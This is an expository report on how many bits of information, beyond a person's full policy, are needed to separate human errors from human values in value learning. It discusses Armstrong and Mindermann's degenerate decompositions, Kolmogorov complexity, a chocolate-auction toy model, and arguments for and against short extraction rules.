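# Description length needed to separate human errors from human values

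## What is being counted: errors, values and bits

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that infer what people value, usually from their behaviour, and then act on it. People pursue what they value, but they also misjudge, forget and repeat mistakes, so a system that learns from behaviour has to decide which parts of it show what someone wants and which are errors. The description length of that distinction is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that someone would have to add to a complete account of a person's behaviour before a machine could tell that person's errors from their values. Some researchers expect this number to be enormous, while others think a few well-chosen assumptions would be nearly enough.

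Part of this disagreement is about people. The rest comes from counting different things under one name.

### Policies, planners and rewards

The vocabulary comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer goals from actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) starts with a person's policy, written π, which maps every situation to what the person would do in it. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy covers what the person would say in reply to any question as well as what they would buy or eat. *Learning human preferences*, an online post on the same problem, calls knowing the policy "black-box" knowledge, which is enough to predict every output but reveals nothing about how the person works internally.

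A reward function, R, represents what the person values by assigning a score to every action in every situation. The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents all of the person's rationality and all of their errors. A planner and a reward function are a decomposition of the observed policy, π, if p(R) = π.

A chess player who keeps losing her queen might want to win but have a planner that overlooks threats, or she might want to lose the queen and plan perfectly. Both decompositions produce the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann's recipe for the second kind works on anybody. It gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that picks the highest score. The result is a degenerate decomposition, which reproduces the policy but is useless as a guide to values. The intended decomposition is the one that fits considered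 human judgement about what is error and what is value.

A system that only has to imitate people doesn't need to separate their errors from their values. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that imitation can at best match human performance, while ambitious value learning looks for a statement of what humans care about that a more capable system could pursue further than humans can. A faithful copy of the chess player loses the queen in the same positions she does, and a system that mistook those losses for a preference would lose it sooner. To play better than she does, a system must know which parts of her behavior to discard.

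The usual shortcut is to assume that people mostly choose well and that their errors are random, with better actions exponentially more likely than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not average out over many observations. If somebody makes the same mistake every week, a system built on this assumption will treat the mistake as a preference.

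### Measuring in bits

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints an object x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the two extremes. A string of n zeros has a very short program, since the program only has to specify n; for a million zeros, their formula gives about 29 bits plus a constant. A million coin flips almost certainly need about a million bits, because without a pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole string.

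Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Kolmogorov had in mind the case where x is the translation of a novel and y is the original. The translation is long, but a reader who already has the original lacks much less information than a whole book contains.

These lengths depend on the programming language. A Java program will run in LISP once somebody adds a compiler of fixed size, so for any two general-purpose languages the complexities of x differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. That constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it does matter when the question is whether something takes five bits or five hundred. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the constant can be as large as one likes, because a contrived language could use the single symbol 0 for the intended decomposition and long strings for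 everything else. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, have short programs. No program can compute K for arbitrary objects, so anyone who wants an actual number has to settle for the length of some workable code.

With that understood, the extra information in a decomposition has an exact expression. Grünwald and Vitányi state the chain rule for any two objects: K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y | x\*) + O(1), where x\* is the shortest program for x and O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with the objects. Applied to a decomposition of π, it becomes

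K(p,R) = K(π) + K(p,R | π\*) + O(1).

The general rule gives the length of the policy, the planner and the reward function together. A short, fixed program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so including the policy adds at most a constant, and the left-hand side can omit it. This requires all three objects to be finite, which we can ensure by using a finite list of situations, however long, and rounding rewards to a fixed number of decimals. The star is needed because the shortest program for the policy carries slightly more information than the policy itself. It also gives the program's length, K(π), which no program can compute from π in general. With plain π instead, the equation holds only up to a small logarithmic term.

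The middle term on the right, K(p,R | π\*), is the quantity in dispute. When (p,R) is the intended decomposition, this report calls it the "extra bits". Rearranging the equation shows that it equals K(p,R) − K(π), which is how much longer the decomposition is than the policy. It cannot fall below zero by more than a constant. The post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that human biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy. This amounts to claiming that the extra bits are greater than zero, without specifying how much greater.

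### Three different lengths

People who argue about the complexity of human error may mean any of three lengths. The first is K(p), the length of the error model alone. (Strictly, the planner includes a person's competence as well as their errors.) The second is K(p,R | π\*), the extra bits still needed once the policy is known. The third is K(p,R | π\*, z), where z is a further source such as a map of the person's brain or a library of human writing. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a work on the mathematics of idealised agents, lists the relevant inequality, which says that side information never lengthens the shortest code by more than a constant. A brain map or a library can therefore reduce the number of extra bits but cannot noticeably increase it.

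A full error model would almost certainly be long. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring bias, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on the price a person will offer. A complete planner has to include every detail of this kind, such as why the pull seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, exactly how strong it is, and in which people.

A long error model can require very few bits beyond those in the policy. Suppose a person has a different susceptibility to anchoring for each of ten thousand goods, with no pattern among them, and each takes 7 bits to record as a percentage. The error model then contains 70,000 bits of numbers. But the policy already includes what the person would offer for each good after hearing a high number and after hearing a low one, so a short program can recover all ten thousand susceptibilities by comparing the two offers. The policy does not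 include the judgement that the difference is an error, but that judgement may be one line long.

In general, the chain rule implies that the planner alone can be no longer than the planner and reward function together, up to a constant, so there must be at least K(p) − K(π) extra bits. The length of an error model is therefore evidence for extra bits only to the extent that it exceeds the length of the entire policy. Showing that a model of human error must be as complicated as a model of human cognition is not, by itself, evidence about the extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this, and after arguing that a reasonable decomposition is complex, they give separate evidence on what they call the key question, whether the decomposition needs information beyond the policy.

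What a person would say about her own mistakes is part of her policy, so asking her adds no data for someone who already has the whole policy. Whether her answers are reliable remains an open question. In a discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant proposes learning from what people say about how they want their lives to go. The reply describes this as itself a model of mistakes, in which anything people do may be mistaken except what they say on that subject. A brain map can add data, because two brains could in principle produce the same policy by different routes. A library written by other people can too, because it is full of judgements about what counts as a mistake and is not part of this person's policy.

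Extra bits are also distinct from ignorance of the policy. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among options that succeed with unknown probabilities. The user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ therefore appears to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). If u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, an option that succeeds half the time appears to succeed 60 per cent of the time. The paper proves that this user's choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user who has the same starting beliefs and whose options succeed at the rates the biased user perceives. An observer who sees only the choices, and who starts with even odds between the two users, remains one bit short of telling them apart however long they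 watch.

They also prove that an observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. If the bias is confirmation bias, so that failures register less the more confident the user already is, the observer can make an option fail repeatedly and see which users stop choosing it. This experiment reveals behaviour in a situation that had not come up before. The policy includes such behaviour by definition, so the bit the experiment settles is not one of the extra bits. The test also assumes that the user wants the payoffs. A user who simply enjoys picking that option would keep picking it through the failures too, and extra bits are needed to determine whether the user persists out of enjoyment or error.

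### A chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example small enough to count by hand. A person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, so the person has reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". The person values their favourite at €40 and the other at €30. Rm denotes the preference for milk, and Rd the preference for dark.

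Before naming the chocolate, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0. A person with the anchoring bias, Ha, bids €10 more after hearing 60 and €10 less after hearing 0. If Ha prefers milk, the bids for milk are €50 and €30, and the bids for dark are €40 and €20. If Ha prefers dark, these pairs of bids are swapped.

An anchored milk-lover's bids could also come from a fully rational person, Hr, who gets satisfaction worth €10 from naming a price close to a number they have just heard. This reward is Ra. The bids don't establish a preference for milk either. Somebody might have a "connotation bias" (Hc, or Hca if anchoring comes with it), so that the pleasant word "sweet" adds €10 to their bid and the unpleasant word "sour" takes €10 off. A dark-lover with this bias bids €30 + €10 for milk and €40 − €10 for dark, exactly as a milk-lover without it would. Or the words might really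 change how much the person enjoys the chocolate, which makes the same €10 a reward, Rc. The number's effect therefore has two possible explanations and the apparent taste for milk has three, which gives six combinations.

| Pairing | How the €50 bid for milk after "60" arises | Bids with the errors removed (milk after 60, milk after 0, dark after 60, dark after 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ha with Rm | 40 taste, 10 number (error) | 40, 40, 30, 30 |
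| Hr with Ra + Rm | 40 taste, 10 number (value) | 50, 30, 40, 20 |
| Hca with Rd | 30 taste, 10 word (error), 10 number (error) | 30, 30, 40, 40 |
| Hc with Ra + Rd | 30 taste, 10 word (error), 10 number (value) | 40, 20, 50, 30 |
| Ha with Rc + Rd | 30 taste, 10 word (value), 10 number (error) | 40, 40, 30, 30 |
| Hr with Rc + Ra + Rd | 30 taste, 10 word (value), 10 number (value) | 50, 30, 40, 20 |

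Picking one of six candidates from an agreed list, with none favoured in advance, takes log2 6 bits, or about 2.6. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* rounds this down to 2.5. For an assistant that only had to bid in this auction, 2 bits would be enough, because the last column has only four different entries. In two pairs of readings, the reasons for the person's bids differ but the bids they should make are the same. The difference in reasons would matter only if the auctioneer changed the descriptions.

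People find most of this easy. *Three anchorings*, another post that uses a chocolate example, observes that almost everyone calls anchoring a bias, and that nobody argues people value naming prices near numbers they have recently heard. This shared judgement rules out three of the six pairings, which saves exactly one bit.

Armstrong considers testing the two readings by letting the person choose which number the auctioneer announces. The rational bidder who enjoys matching numbers should ask for 0, to enjoy matching a low price. The anchored bidder should ask for their own true valuation, or pick at random if unaware of the bias. But if the person does ask for their true valuation, the rational reading can still be kept by adding a reward for naming such numbers when invited to. Armstrong argues that this addition looks contrived only to someone who already assumes that people want money,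 pursue it fairly efficiently and regard the announced number as irrelevant, and that a machine that has only watched behaviour has no such assumptions. He relies here on his earlier proof with Mindermann that simplicity alone does not pick out the intended decomposition.

Now suppose a person's life contains a hundred such ambiguities, each with six readings, and that resolving one gives no hint about the others. There are then 6 to the power of 100 combinations, and specifying the right one takes about 258 bits. A cleverer encoding can rarely shorten this by much. By the counting argument that Grünwald and Vitányi give for strings, at most one combination in about a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter.

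Suppose instead that a single rule settles every case, such as "Count every pull from an irrelevant number or word as error." The description is then as long as the rule, however many cases there are. This rule has 60 characters, or 480 bits at 8 bits per character. The plain list is shorter for a hundred ambiguities, but the rule is shorter from 186 on. At ten thousand, the list needs nearly 26,000 bits and the rule still needs 480, provided the machine already has a definition of "irrelevant." Otherwise, the length of that definition must be added.

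Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same counting problem. In the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews, a reward function has one number for each action in each situation. The policy has one fewer free number per situation, because the probabilities of the available actions must add up to one. Even if the person's beliefs and patience are known, one number per situation remains undetermined. The analyst can fill this gap by treating the reward of one reference action in each situation as known. Setting all of those rewards to zero takes one short instruction, while listing them individually takes one number per situation. But the zeros may be wrong, and then the inferred rewards will differ from the true ones.

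A normative assumption is one that selects among decompositions but cannot be established from observed behaviour. Both sides of the debate accept that at least one is necessary. One side holds that the ambiguities in human behaviour are mostly unrelated. What counts as an error then depends on countless particular judgements, so the number of extra bits keeps growing as the system takes in more of life, and a usable model of error is about as complex as a model of human cognition. The other side holds that a few answers cover most cases. These might come from structural assumptions, self-reports, or second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own ways of deciding, such as wanting not to be swayed by a random number. The number of extra bits then levels off at roughly the length of a rule, and if the rule's words need defining, human writing already contains the definitions.

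*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that the extra information has to come from somewhere, but suggests that a system with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a pointer, in the form of an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. A reader asked in the comments whether that would really yield the right assumptions. The reply was that it would not, but that it would come much closer than the alternatives and might be refined until it did.

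## Arguments that the separation needs many extra bits

One reason to expect many extra bits is that separating errors from values looks hard even when the person's whole policy is known. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this version the "easy goal inference problem". The solver has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open and thinks it would still be very hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

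Christiano traces the difficulty to the error model, because only the error model can take a system beyond mimicry. Simple error models, such as the usual assumption of random mistakes, work in narrow domains like driving from one point to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, because human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thinks that specifying how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning doesn't help, because it rewards accurate prediction and every decomposition of the same policy predicts equally well.

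This comparison concerns only K(p), so by itself it is no evidence that the separation needs extra bits. The easy problem assumes that the policy is already known, so the fact that it is still unsolved is better evidence. But it is evidence of difficulty, and a short description can still be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only as long as sixteen typed characters, yet nobody can find one by trying every possible key. A correct guess at a key is at least easy to recognise, whereas the only available test of a decomposition is human judgement.

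Christiano also suspects that cognitive science may show that the question wasn't well defined. There would then be no single intended decomposition to specify. His version of the task accepts any reasonable answer, so the relevant number of extra bits is the smallest that specifies an acceptable decomposition. This could be much smaller than the number needed to specify a particular one.

### Tens of petabytes

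An older forum post, *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, offers a figure. It starts with the failure of treating people as ideal optimisers and looking for the simplest utility function (a scoring of outcomes) that explains what they do. That function would record confirmation bias, limited intelligence and every other flaw in human thinking as goals. Adding every bias in the psychology literature to the ideal optimiser and fitting the utility function again would not fully solve the problem, because any bias missing from the literature would still be recorded as a goal, perhaps permanently.

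The post therefore considers an experiment in which researchers would pay a representative sample of people to perform tasks with simple goals, under intense surveillance. A machine would then work out how people get from a known goal to their actions. The post argues that if this process is a function of the brain's state, nobody should trust a model of it based on less data than the entropy of the brain, which the post puts at tens of petabytes.

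Ten petabytes is 8 × 10¹⁶ bits. This figure refers to the data needed to learn the whole human decision process from scratch. It is a poor bound on the extra bits because someone who already has the policy has most of what those data would provide. Even for K(p), it is closer to an upper bound than a lower bound, since a process that runs on a brain needs no more description than the brain does and may need far less.

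The design of the experiment suggests that the separation needs few extra bits. The machine can tell errors from goals because the experimenters chose the goal. If they pay someone to stack blocks, the machine counts whatever fails to get blocks stacked as error. This relies on the normative assumption that people want what the experimenters pay them to do and aren't trying to look clever or get home early. The assumption may be false, but it takes only one sentence to state, and nearly all of the petabytes would describe how people behave.

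### Why useless decompositions are short

Armstrong and Mindermann's work deals with the right quantity, because they assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. An early version of their paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), begins with the point that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return the policy π regardless.

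Choosing the wrong reward function can lead to high regret, which is the gap between the total reward that the best policy would earn and the total that the chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur. Their result follows from the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst achievable totals. Human behaviour can't rule out either R or −R, under which the best and worst policies change places. If a policy's total under R is in the lower half of the range, its regret under R is at least half the gap; otherwise, its regret under −R is at least half the gap.

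The usual way to get around results like this is to prefer simpler hypotheses. The paper's main contribution is to show that three useless decompositions are among the simplest.

| Decomposition | Planner | Reward function | Score of the person's action minus the best available score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, (pπ, 0) | Returns π whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything | 0 in every situation |
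| Greedy, (pg, Rπ) | Picks the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | 0 in every situation |
| Anti-greedy, (−pg, −Rπ) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | −1 in every situation |

Under the indifferent pair, the chess player who keeps losing her queen wants nothing. Under the greedy pair, she wants exactly the moves she makes. Under the anti-greedy pair, she hates every move she makes and acts perfectly against her own wishes.

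To show that these pairs are short, the published version of the paper uses six basic operations:

- attach the zero reward function to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
- apply a planner to its reward function, which gives the policy
- put a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into the reward function that scores 1 for following it

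Chains of these operations convert any decomposition of π into any of the degenerate ones. One chain produces the greedy pair by applying p to R to recover π, turning π into Rπ, and attaching the greedy planner. A programming language is "c-reasonable" if each of these conversions, and the double minus sign on its own, adds at most c bits to the shortest description of any pair.

Converting the shortest decomposition of π into the greedy pair adds at most c bits, so the greedy pair is within c bits of the minimum. The same argument works for the other two pairs.

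Armstrong and Mindermann's pseudo-code for the pieces gives a rough size for c. The longest piece, the reward function Rπ, adds about sixty characters to a program for the policy, which is under 500 bits at 8 bits per character. A real programming language would need somewhat more, but this is still tiny compared with any plausible description of everything a person would do.

The minus signs cause a separate problem. The planner −p is defined so that −p(R) = p(−R), so applying it to −R returns p(R), which is π. If the intended decomposition is (p, R), then (−p, −R) also reproduces the policy, but it pairs the opposite values with a planner that is exactly wrong about how to pursue them. Negating both p and R adds at most c bits, and negating them again restores the original and also adds at most c bits, so the two decompositions differ in length by at most c. A preference for short descriptions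 therefore does little to distinguish someone who loves their children from someone who hates them.

Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting running time as well as length might exclude the greedy pair, whose planner has to run the policy once for every possible action, but not the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy pair also avoids exclusion if planners may read the source code of reward functions. The planner can then check whether the reward function is just a wrapper around π and, if it is, run π directly.

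Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function fails because every degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be of similar length would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one could satisfy this rule by sorting situations into two groups with some simple test, then using the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a sensible decomposition would be shorter than this combined pair.

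### Where the proof stops

The early version of the paper has a theorem that the intended decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones, which none of the above shows. The theorem uses the quantity in the last column of the table, the score of what the person does minus the best available score. This difference is the same in every situation for the degenerate pairs. It presumably varies a great deal in the intended decomposition, because people err more in some situations than in others and because good long-term planning often means passing up the highest immediate score.

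Let B be the complete list of these shortfalls for the intended decomposition, and let C be a constant large enough to cover the basic operations. The theorem assumes that describing π and B together takes more than 5C bits beyond describing π. Generating both π and B from the intended decomposition takes at most C extra bits, so the decomposition itself must be more than 4C bits longer than π. The degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits longer than π, so they are shorter than the intended decomposition.

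The result depends entirely on the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a simple way of getting from the policy to B would undermine it. A reviewer for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work. The reviewer also pointed out that C had no upper limit, and that a larger C would make the theorem's assumptions stronger. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's response, the reviewer found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

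The published paper states this claim as Conjecture 9, which holds that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable decomposition of a human policy is not among the shortest ones. Nobody can prove this as it stands, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable decomposition, and doing so would already solve most of the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann instead support it by citing the amount of detail in human biases, the number of contingent judgements that go into calling something a bias, and the failure of past attempts to find a simple decomposition.

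B depends only on the policy and the reward function, so a short program can compute every shortfall from π and R, and K(B | π\*) ≤ K(R | π\*) + O(1). Once the policy and R are known, B needs at most a constant number of extra bits, even if it has a different entry for each of a billion situations. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, technically, a system needs to infer only the reward function, and that the planner matters as a way of getting to it. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of bits needed to pick out R.

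Even given a person's complete policy, somebody has to decide what it would be rational for that person to do. Many of these judgements are contingent, meaning they could have gone differently. The number of bits needed to specify them depends on how often one judgement determines others.

Some philosophers think human values have more structure than this picture allows. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, rejects the common view that values are irreducibly complex. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin surely values, such as health. In his account, most values are instrumental. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of everything else the person cares about.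 For example, someone who wants to avoid flu and believes a vaccine helps will want the vaccine.

If he is right, a long list of wants could follow from a few basic ones, and R would be much shorter than it seems. That wouldn't necessarily reduce the extra bits, which are the difference in length between the description of the planner and reward function and the description of the policy. The planner and reward function generate the policy, so a shorter description of them also shortens the description of the policy.

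De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a machine should help somebody smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe that it has little effect on their health. This is the kind of question Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. One general rule about false beliefs might settle this case and millions like it, or the right answer might depend on the belief, the person and the stakes in no particular pattern. The conjecture implies many extra bits only if cases without a pattern are common, and Armstrong and Mindermann have not counted them.

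The record of past failures is weaker evidence. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long studied rationality without producing a simple procedure that turns behaviour into values. But none of them had anyone's complete policy to work with, and the number of possible procedures is enormous. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, each only as long as 125 typed characters. If one of them is the right procedure, it isn't surprising that no one has found it.

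Even if Conjecture 9 is true, it gives only a lower bound on the number of extra bits. A decomposition counts as "among the shortest" if it is within c bits of the minimum, so the conjecture amounts to the claim that the separation needs more than c extra bits. If c is 500, the conjecture holds whether the separation needs 1,000 extra bits or a trillion. It is therefore consistent with the view that a paragraph of instructions would be enough.

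### The laws of physics

The information argument, that human biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy, is a shorter version of the same case. It is clearly correct in one sense. If someone squares a number and gets 144, we can't tell from the result whether they started with 12 or −12, so the starting number contains more information than the result, but only one bit more.

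Critics go further and deny that the intended decomposition has to be any longer than the policy. Suppose the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour stores their reward function R and applies their planner p to it. This assumption, the sufficiency hypothesis, is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. The degenerate pairs are short because they contain the shortest program for the policy, and under this hypothesis that program consists of p and R. The greedy pair would then be the intended decomposition with a wrapper around it, and would normally be a little longer. A search from the shortest program upwards would find p and R first. The size of p and R would be no objection, because the policy would be just as large.

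The critics add that, if the argument for the conjecture works, it seems to work equally well against physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe as the result of laws acting on initial conditions. One could instead propose a void and a single law that the whole of history happens, or put the whole of history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Either version can use the shortest description of history, so neither is much longer than the best physical theory. The correct theory is complicated, physicists haven't finished finding it, and it contains information that history alone doesn't, about what would have happened if things had been different. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude from this that a preference for simplicity can't lead to the laws of nature.

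I think the analogy fails at an important point.

A physicist who adopts a degenerate theory still predicts every event correctly, and prediction is most of what the theory is for. Someone who adopts a degenerate decomposition also predicts every action correctly, but then gives the reward function alone to a machine to pursue. Two minus signs that cancel out are harmless in a theory of motion, but in a decomposition one of them is in the reward function, so using that function alone reverses the machine's goals.

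Physicists need to separate laws from initial conditions when they ask what would have happened otherwise. If the only law were that history happens as it did, posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. But physicists can run experiments to learn what would have happened, whereas a complete policy already contains the result of every behavioural experiment and still doesn't determine how to split it into a planner and a reward function. The laws of physics also turn the state of the world at one moment into its state at the next, so history provides a vast number of examples of inputs and outputs. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, so each person provides only one example of the output and none of the input.

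The analogy shows only that the intended decomposition isn't necessarily longer just because useless ones are short.

The simplest explanation of a person's behavior does sometimes seem to identify what they want. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives ineffectively, and gives mostly when others are watching. We could believe him and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or we could suppose that he wants to be seen to care. The second account is shorter, and many people would also think it true. But both accounts assume that he pursues his goals with ordinary competence, so the comparison is only between possible values for a roughly rational man and does not include the greedy pair.

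### Near-ties and zipped files

A more general objection to the sufficiency hypothesis is that the intended decomposition has too many competitors. If N decompositions have about the same complexity and nothing favours the intended one, the chance that it is the shortest is about 1 in N. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that small differences in complexity matter. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory produces another theory of nearly the same length, but the twist takes extra bits, so a search that starts with the shortest theories will reach the original first.

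That reply covers competitors that are distorted versions of the intended decomposition, but not those that have nothing to do with planners and rewards. It would be surprising if human brains contained a reward function that drives everything people do, and most people who take the sufficiency hypothesis seriously also doubt that they do. They expect a mature science of the mind to explain behaviour by many interacting components, leaving people to argue about which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

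Deciding which components are values and which are errors might take a long argument, but the outcome could be recorded in few bits. Sorting 500 components takes at most 500 bits, one for each, provided each component belongs wholly to one side. If the same component produces both a person's loyalty and their blindness to a friend's faults, someone has to divide it further, which takes more bits.

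One argument for the opposing view uses an analogy with two files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the second unpacks into the same picture and another, intricate picture. If the two pictures are even slightly independent, the second file has to be larger than the first. The first file stands for a degenerate decomposition, the shared picture for the policy, and the intricate picture for the facts about a person's biases.

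The strength of the analogy depends on how independent the two pictures are. If the second is a photographic negative of the first, storing it takes almost no extra space, however intricate it looks. The sufficiency hypothesis is in effect the claim that the facts about bias are like the negative, so using the analogy against it assumes that the hypothesis is false. Defenders of the conjecture accept that a simple route from the policy to the biases might exist, but they say someone has to produce it, and they take the fact that nobody has as evidence that it doesn't exist. Their argument then rests again on the record of past failures.

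### How many bits the competitors can cost

Let d be the number of bits by which the intended decomposition is longer than the shortest program for the policy. By the chain rule, d is also the number of extra bits needed for the separation, up to a constant. This many bits is enough, even though the number of possible programs doubles with every added bit, because very few of those programs output this particular policy.

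To see this, imagine feeding a computer random bits as its program, in a language where every program marks its own end. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. Adding these probabilities for every program that outputs x gives P(x), the chance of getting x at random. The coding theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves, sets a limit on this sum:

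P(x) ≤ a · 2^−K(x),

where a is a constant that doesn't depend on x. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) puts the same fact another way: all the programs for x together are at most a constant times as probable as the shortest one alone.

Now let N be the number of programs that output π and are at most d bits longer than the shortest. Each of them contributes at least 2^−(K(π)+d) to P(π). Together they contribute at least N · 2^−(K(π)+d), which can't exceed a · 2^−K(π). Therefore

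N ≤ a · 2^d.

The idea behind the theorem explains why. If k programs of length n output the same x, then x also has a program of length n − log2 k + O(1) (Banerjee, 2026, *A Geometric Coding Theorem*). If a million programs tied for the shortest, another would be about 20 bits shorter, give or take a constant, so the million would not be the shortest.

Picking one program from a list of N takes log2 N bits. A machine with the shortest program for the policy π can generate the list by running all programs up to the given length in parallel and listing those that output π. The intended decomposition, together with the instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, is on that list. Specifying its position takes at most about d bits. Specifying where the list ends takes a few more bits, though the chain rule guarantees a code that doesn't need them.

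The bound implies that if N competitors are no longer than the intended decomposition, d must be at least log2 N, less a constant. The earlier near-tie objection therefore gives a lower limit on the extra bits, but a modest one. A thousand competitors imply about 10 bits and a million about 20.

Two bits are enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs, but others that are almost as degenerate then take their place. By the time someone has excluded all of those, they may have specified the intended decomposition by hand. Even then, the full specification takes only about d bits with an efficient code.

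The two sides disagree about the size of d, which neither has measured. The six readings of the chocolate auction gave 2.6 bits for one small part of one person's life, and nobody has made a similar estimate for a whole life. The two sides also face different burdens of proof. A single 500-bit procedure that takes the policy and returns the intended decomposition would show that d is at most about 500, provided people agree that the result is the intended one.

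Nothing comparable is available to show that d is large. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* includes Gregory Chaitin's theorem that no fixed set of axioms can prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain threshold, which is roughly the complexity of the axioms. The notes use 5,000 bits as an illustrative figure for the standard axioms of set theory. The same reasoning applies to complexity given the policy. If d is a million bits, there may be no proof of it, and the case would have to rest on how the number of bits grows as people try to write the procedure down.

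## Arguments that a short rule is enough

Some proposed procedures for inferring values from behaviour fit in a paragraph. Armstrong argues that the intended decomposition is complex, but also points out that a simple rule can single out a complex reward function. The phrase "The first chapter of Emma" is 25 characters long, but it identifies a few thousand words for anyone who owns the book. A rule for extracting values can be short in the same way, because it can draw on all the information the machine already has about the person.

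Armstrong's example is a rule that reads an agent's source code and looks for three things:

- a reward part, which takes the agent's history and returns a number
- a planning part, which takes the reward part and the history and returns an action
- a guarantee that the agent always chooses its actions by running the planning part on the reward part

If all three are there, the rule returns the reward part. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero for everything.

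This rule works on many agents whose programmers kept the two parts separate. A chess program might store an 8-bit value for each of a billion positions. A scanning program of a few thousand bits could find that 8-billion-bit reward function as easily as a one-line one. The scanning program would miss some agents, because no program can check such a property for all possible code and because a programmer could disguise the two parts.

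On a human brain, which isn't divided so neatly, the rule would return zero. Armstrong therefore wants a longer rule that works on humans. It doesn't have to work on a squid or a thermostat, so it can include any number of facts about how human minds work. It might be complicated, but Armstrong sees no reason in advance why it should be as complicated as the values it extracts. He doesn't estimate how long it would be.

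### Behaviour, mechanism and meaning

The scanning rule reads code, so it needs more than the agent's policy. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Someone with black-box knowledge has only the agent's policy. Someone with white-box knowledge also has the code and can follow it step by step, but every name in it is a random string of letters. Someone with structured white-box knowledge can also tell which parts of the code are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

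Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so knowing how a robot behaves doesn't tell us what its code is. Armstrong thinks a preference for simple explanations works well for inferring the code from the behaviour, but fails at the next step, labelling the parts of the code. If we require only that observations feed into beliefs and preferences, which then feed into the action selector, somebody could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and still meet the requirement. They could also shrink both parts to wires that pass information along, and call the rest of the robot its action selector. This second labelling is nearly the indifferent decomposition, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it needs no boundaries between the parts.

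Adding assumptions rules out more of these labellings. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in preferences often come with a personal crisis. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a few assumptions like these let an algorithm work out the rest of a person's beliefs, preferences and biases. In the pessimistic scenario, these are so tangled that even a large set of examples isn't enough to separate them.

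One argument for optimism is that preferences may be a natural part of any short account of behaviour. In hockey, for example, the teams change ends for the second period, and each player then attacks the goal they were defending. A description of the game that separates what a team wants from how it plays needs only one fact changed, while a description without that separation has to be rewritten from scratch. Armstrong replies that people find this separation easy because they already have a theory of mind, and that only experiments can show whether it would be easy for a machine without one.

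A different worry is that no part of the mechanism corresponds to preferences. Preferences might be something observers calculate from many parts at once, as an economist calculates inflation from thousands of prices. The rule would then have to include the calculation, and nobody knows how long a description that would take.

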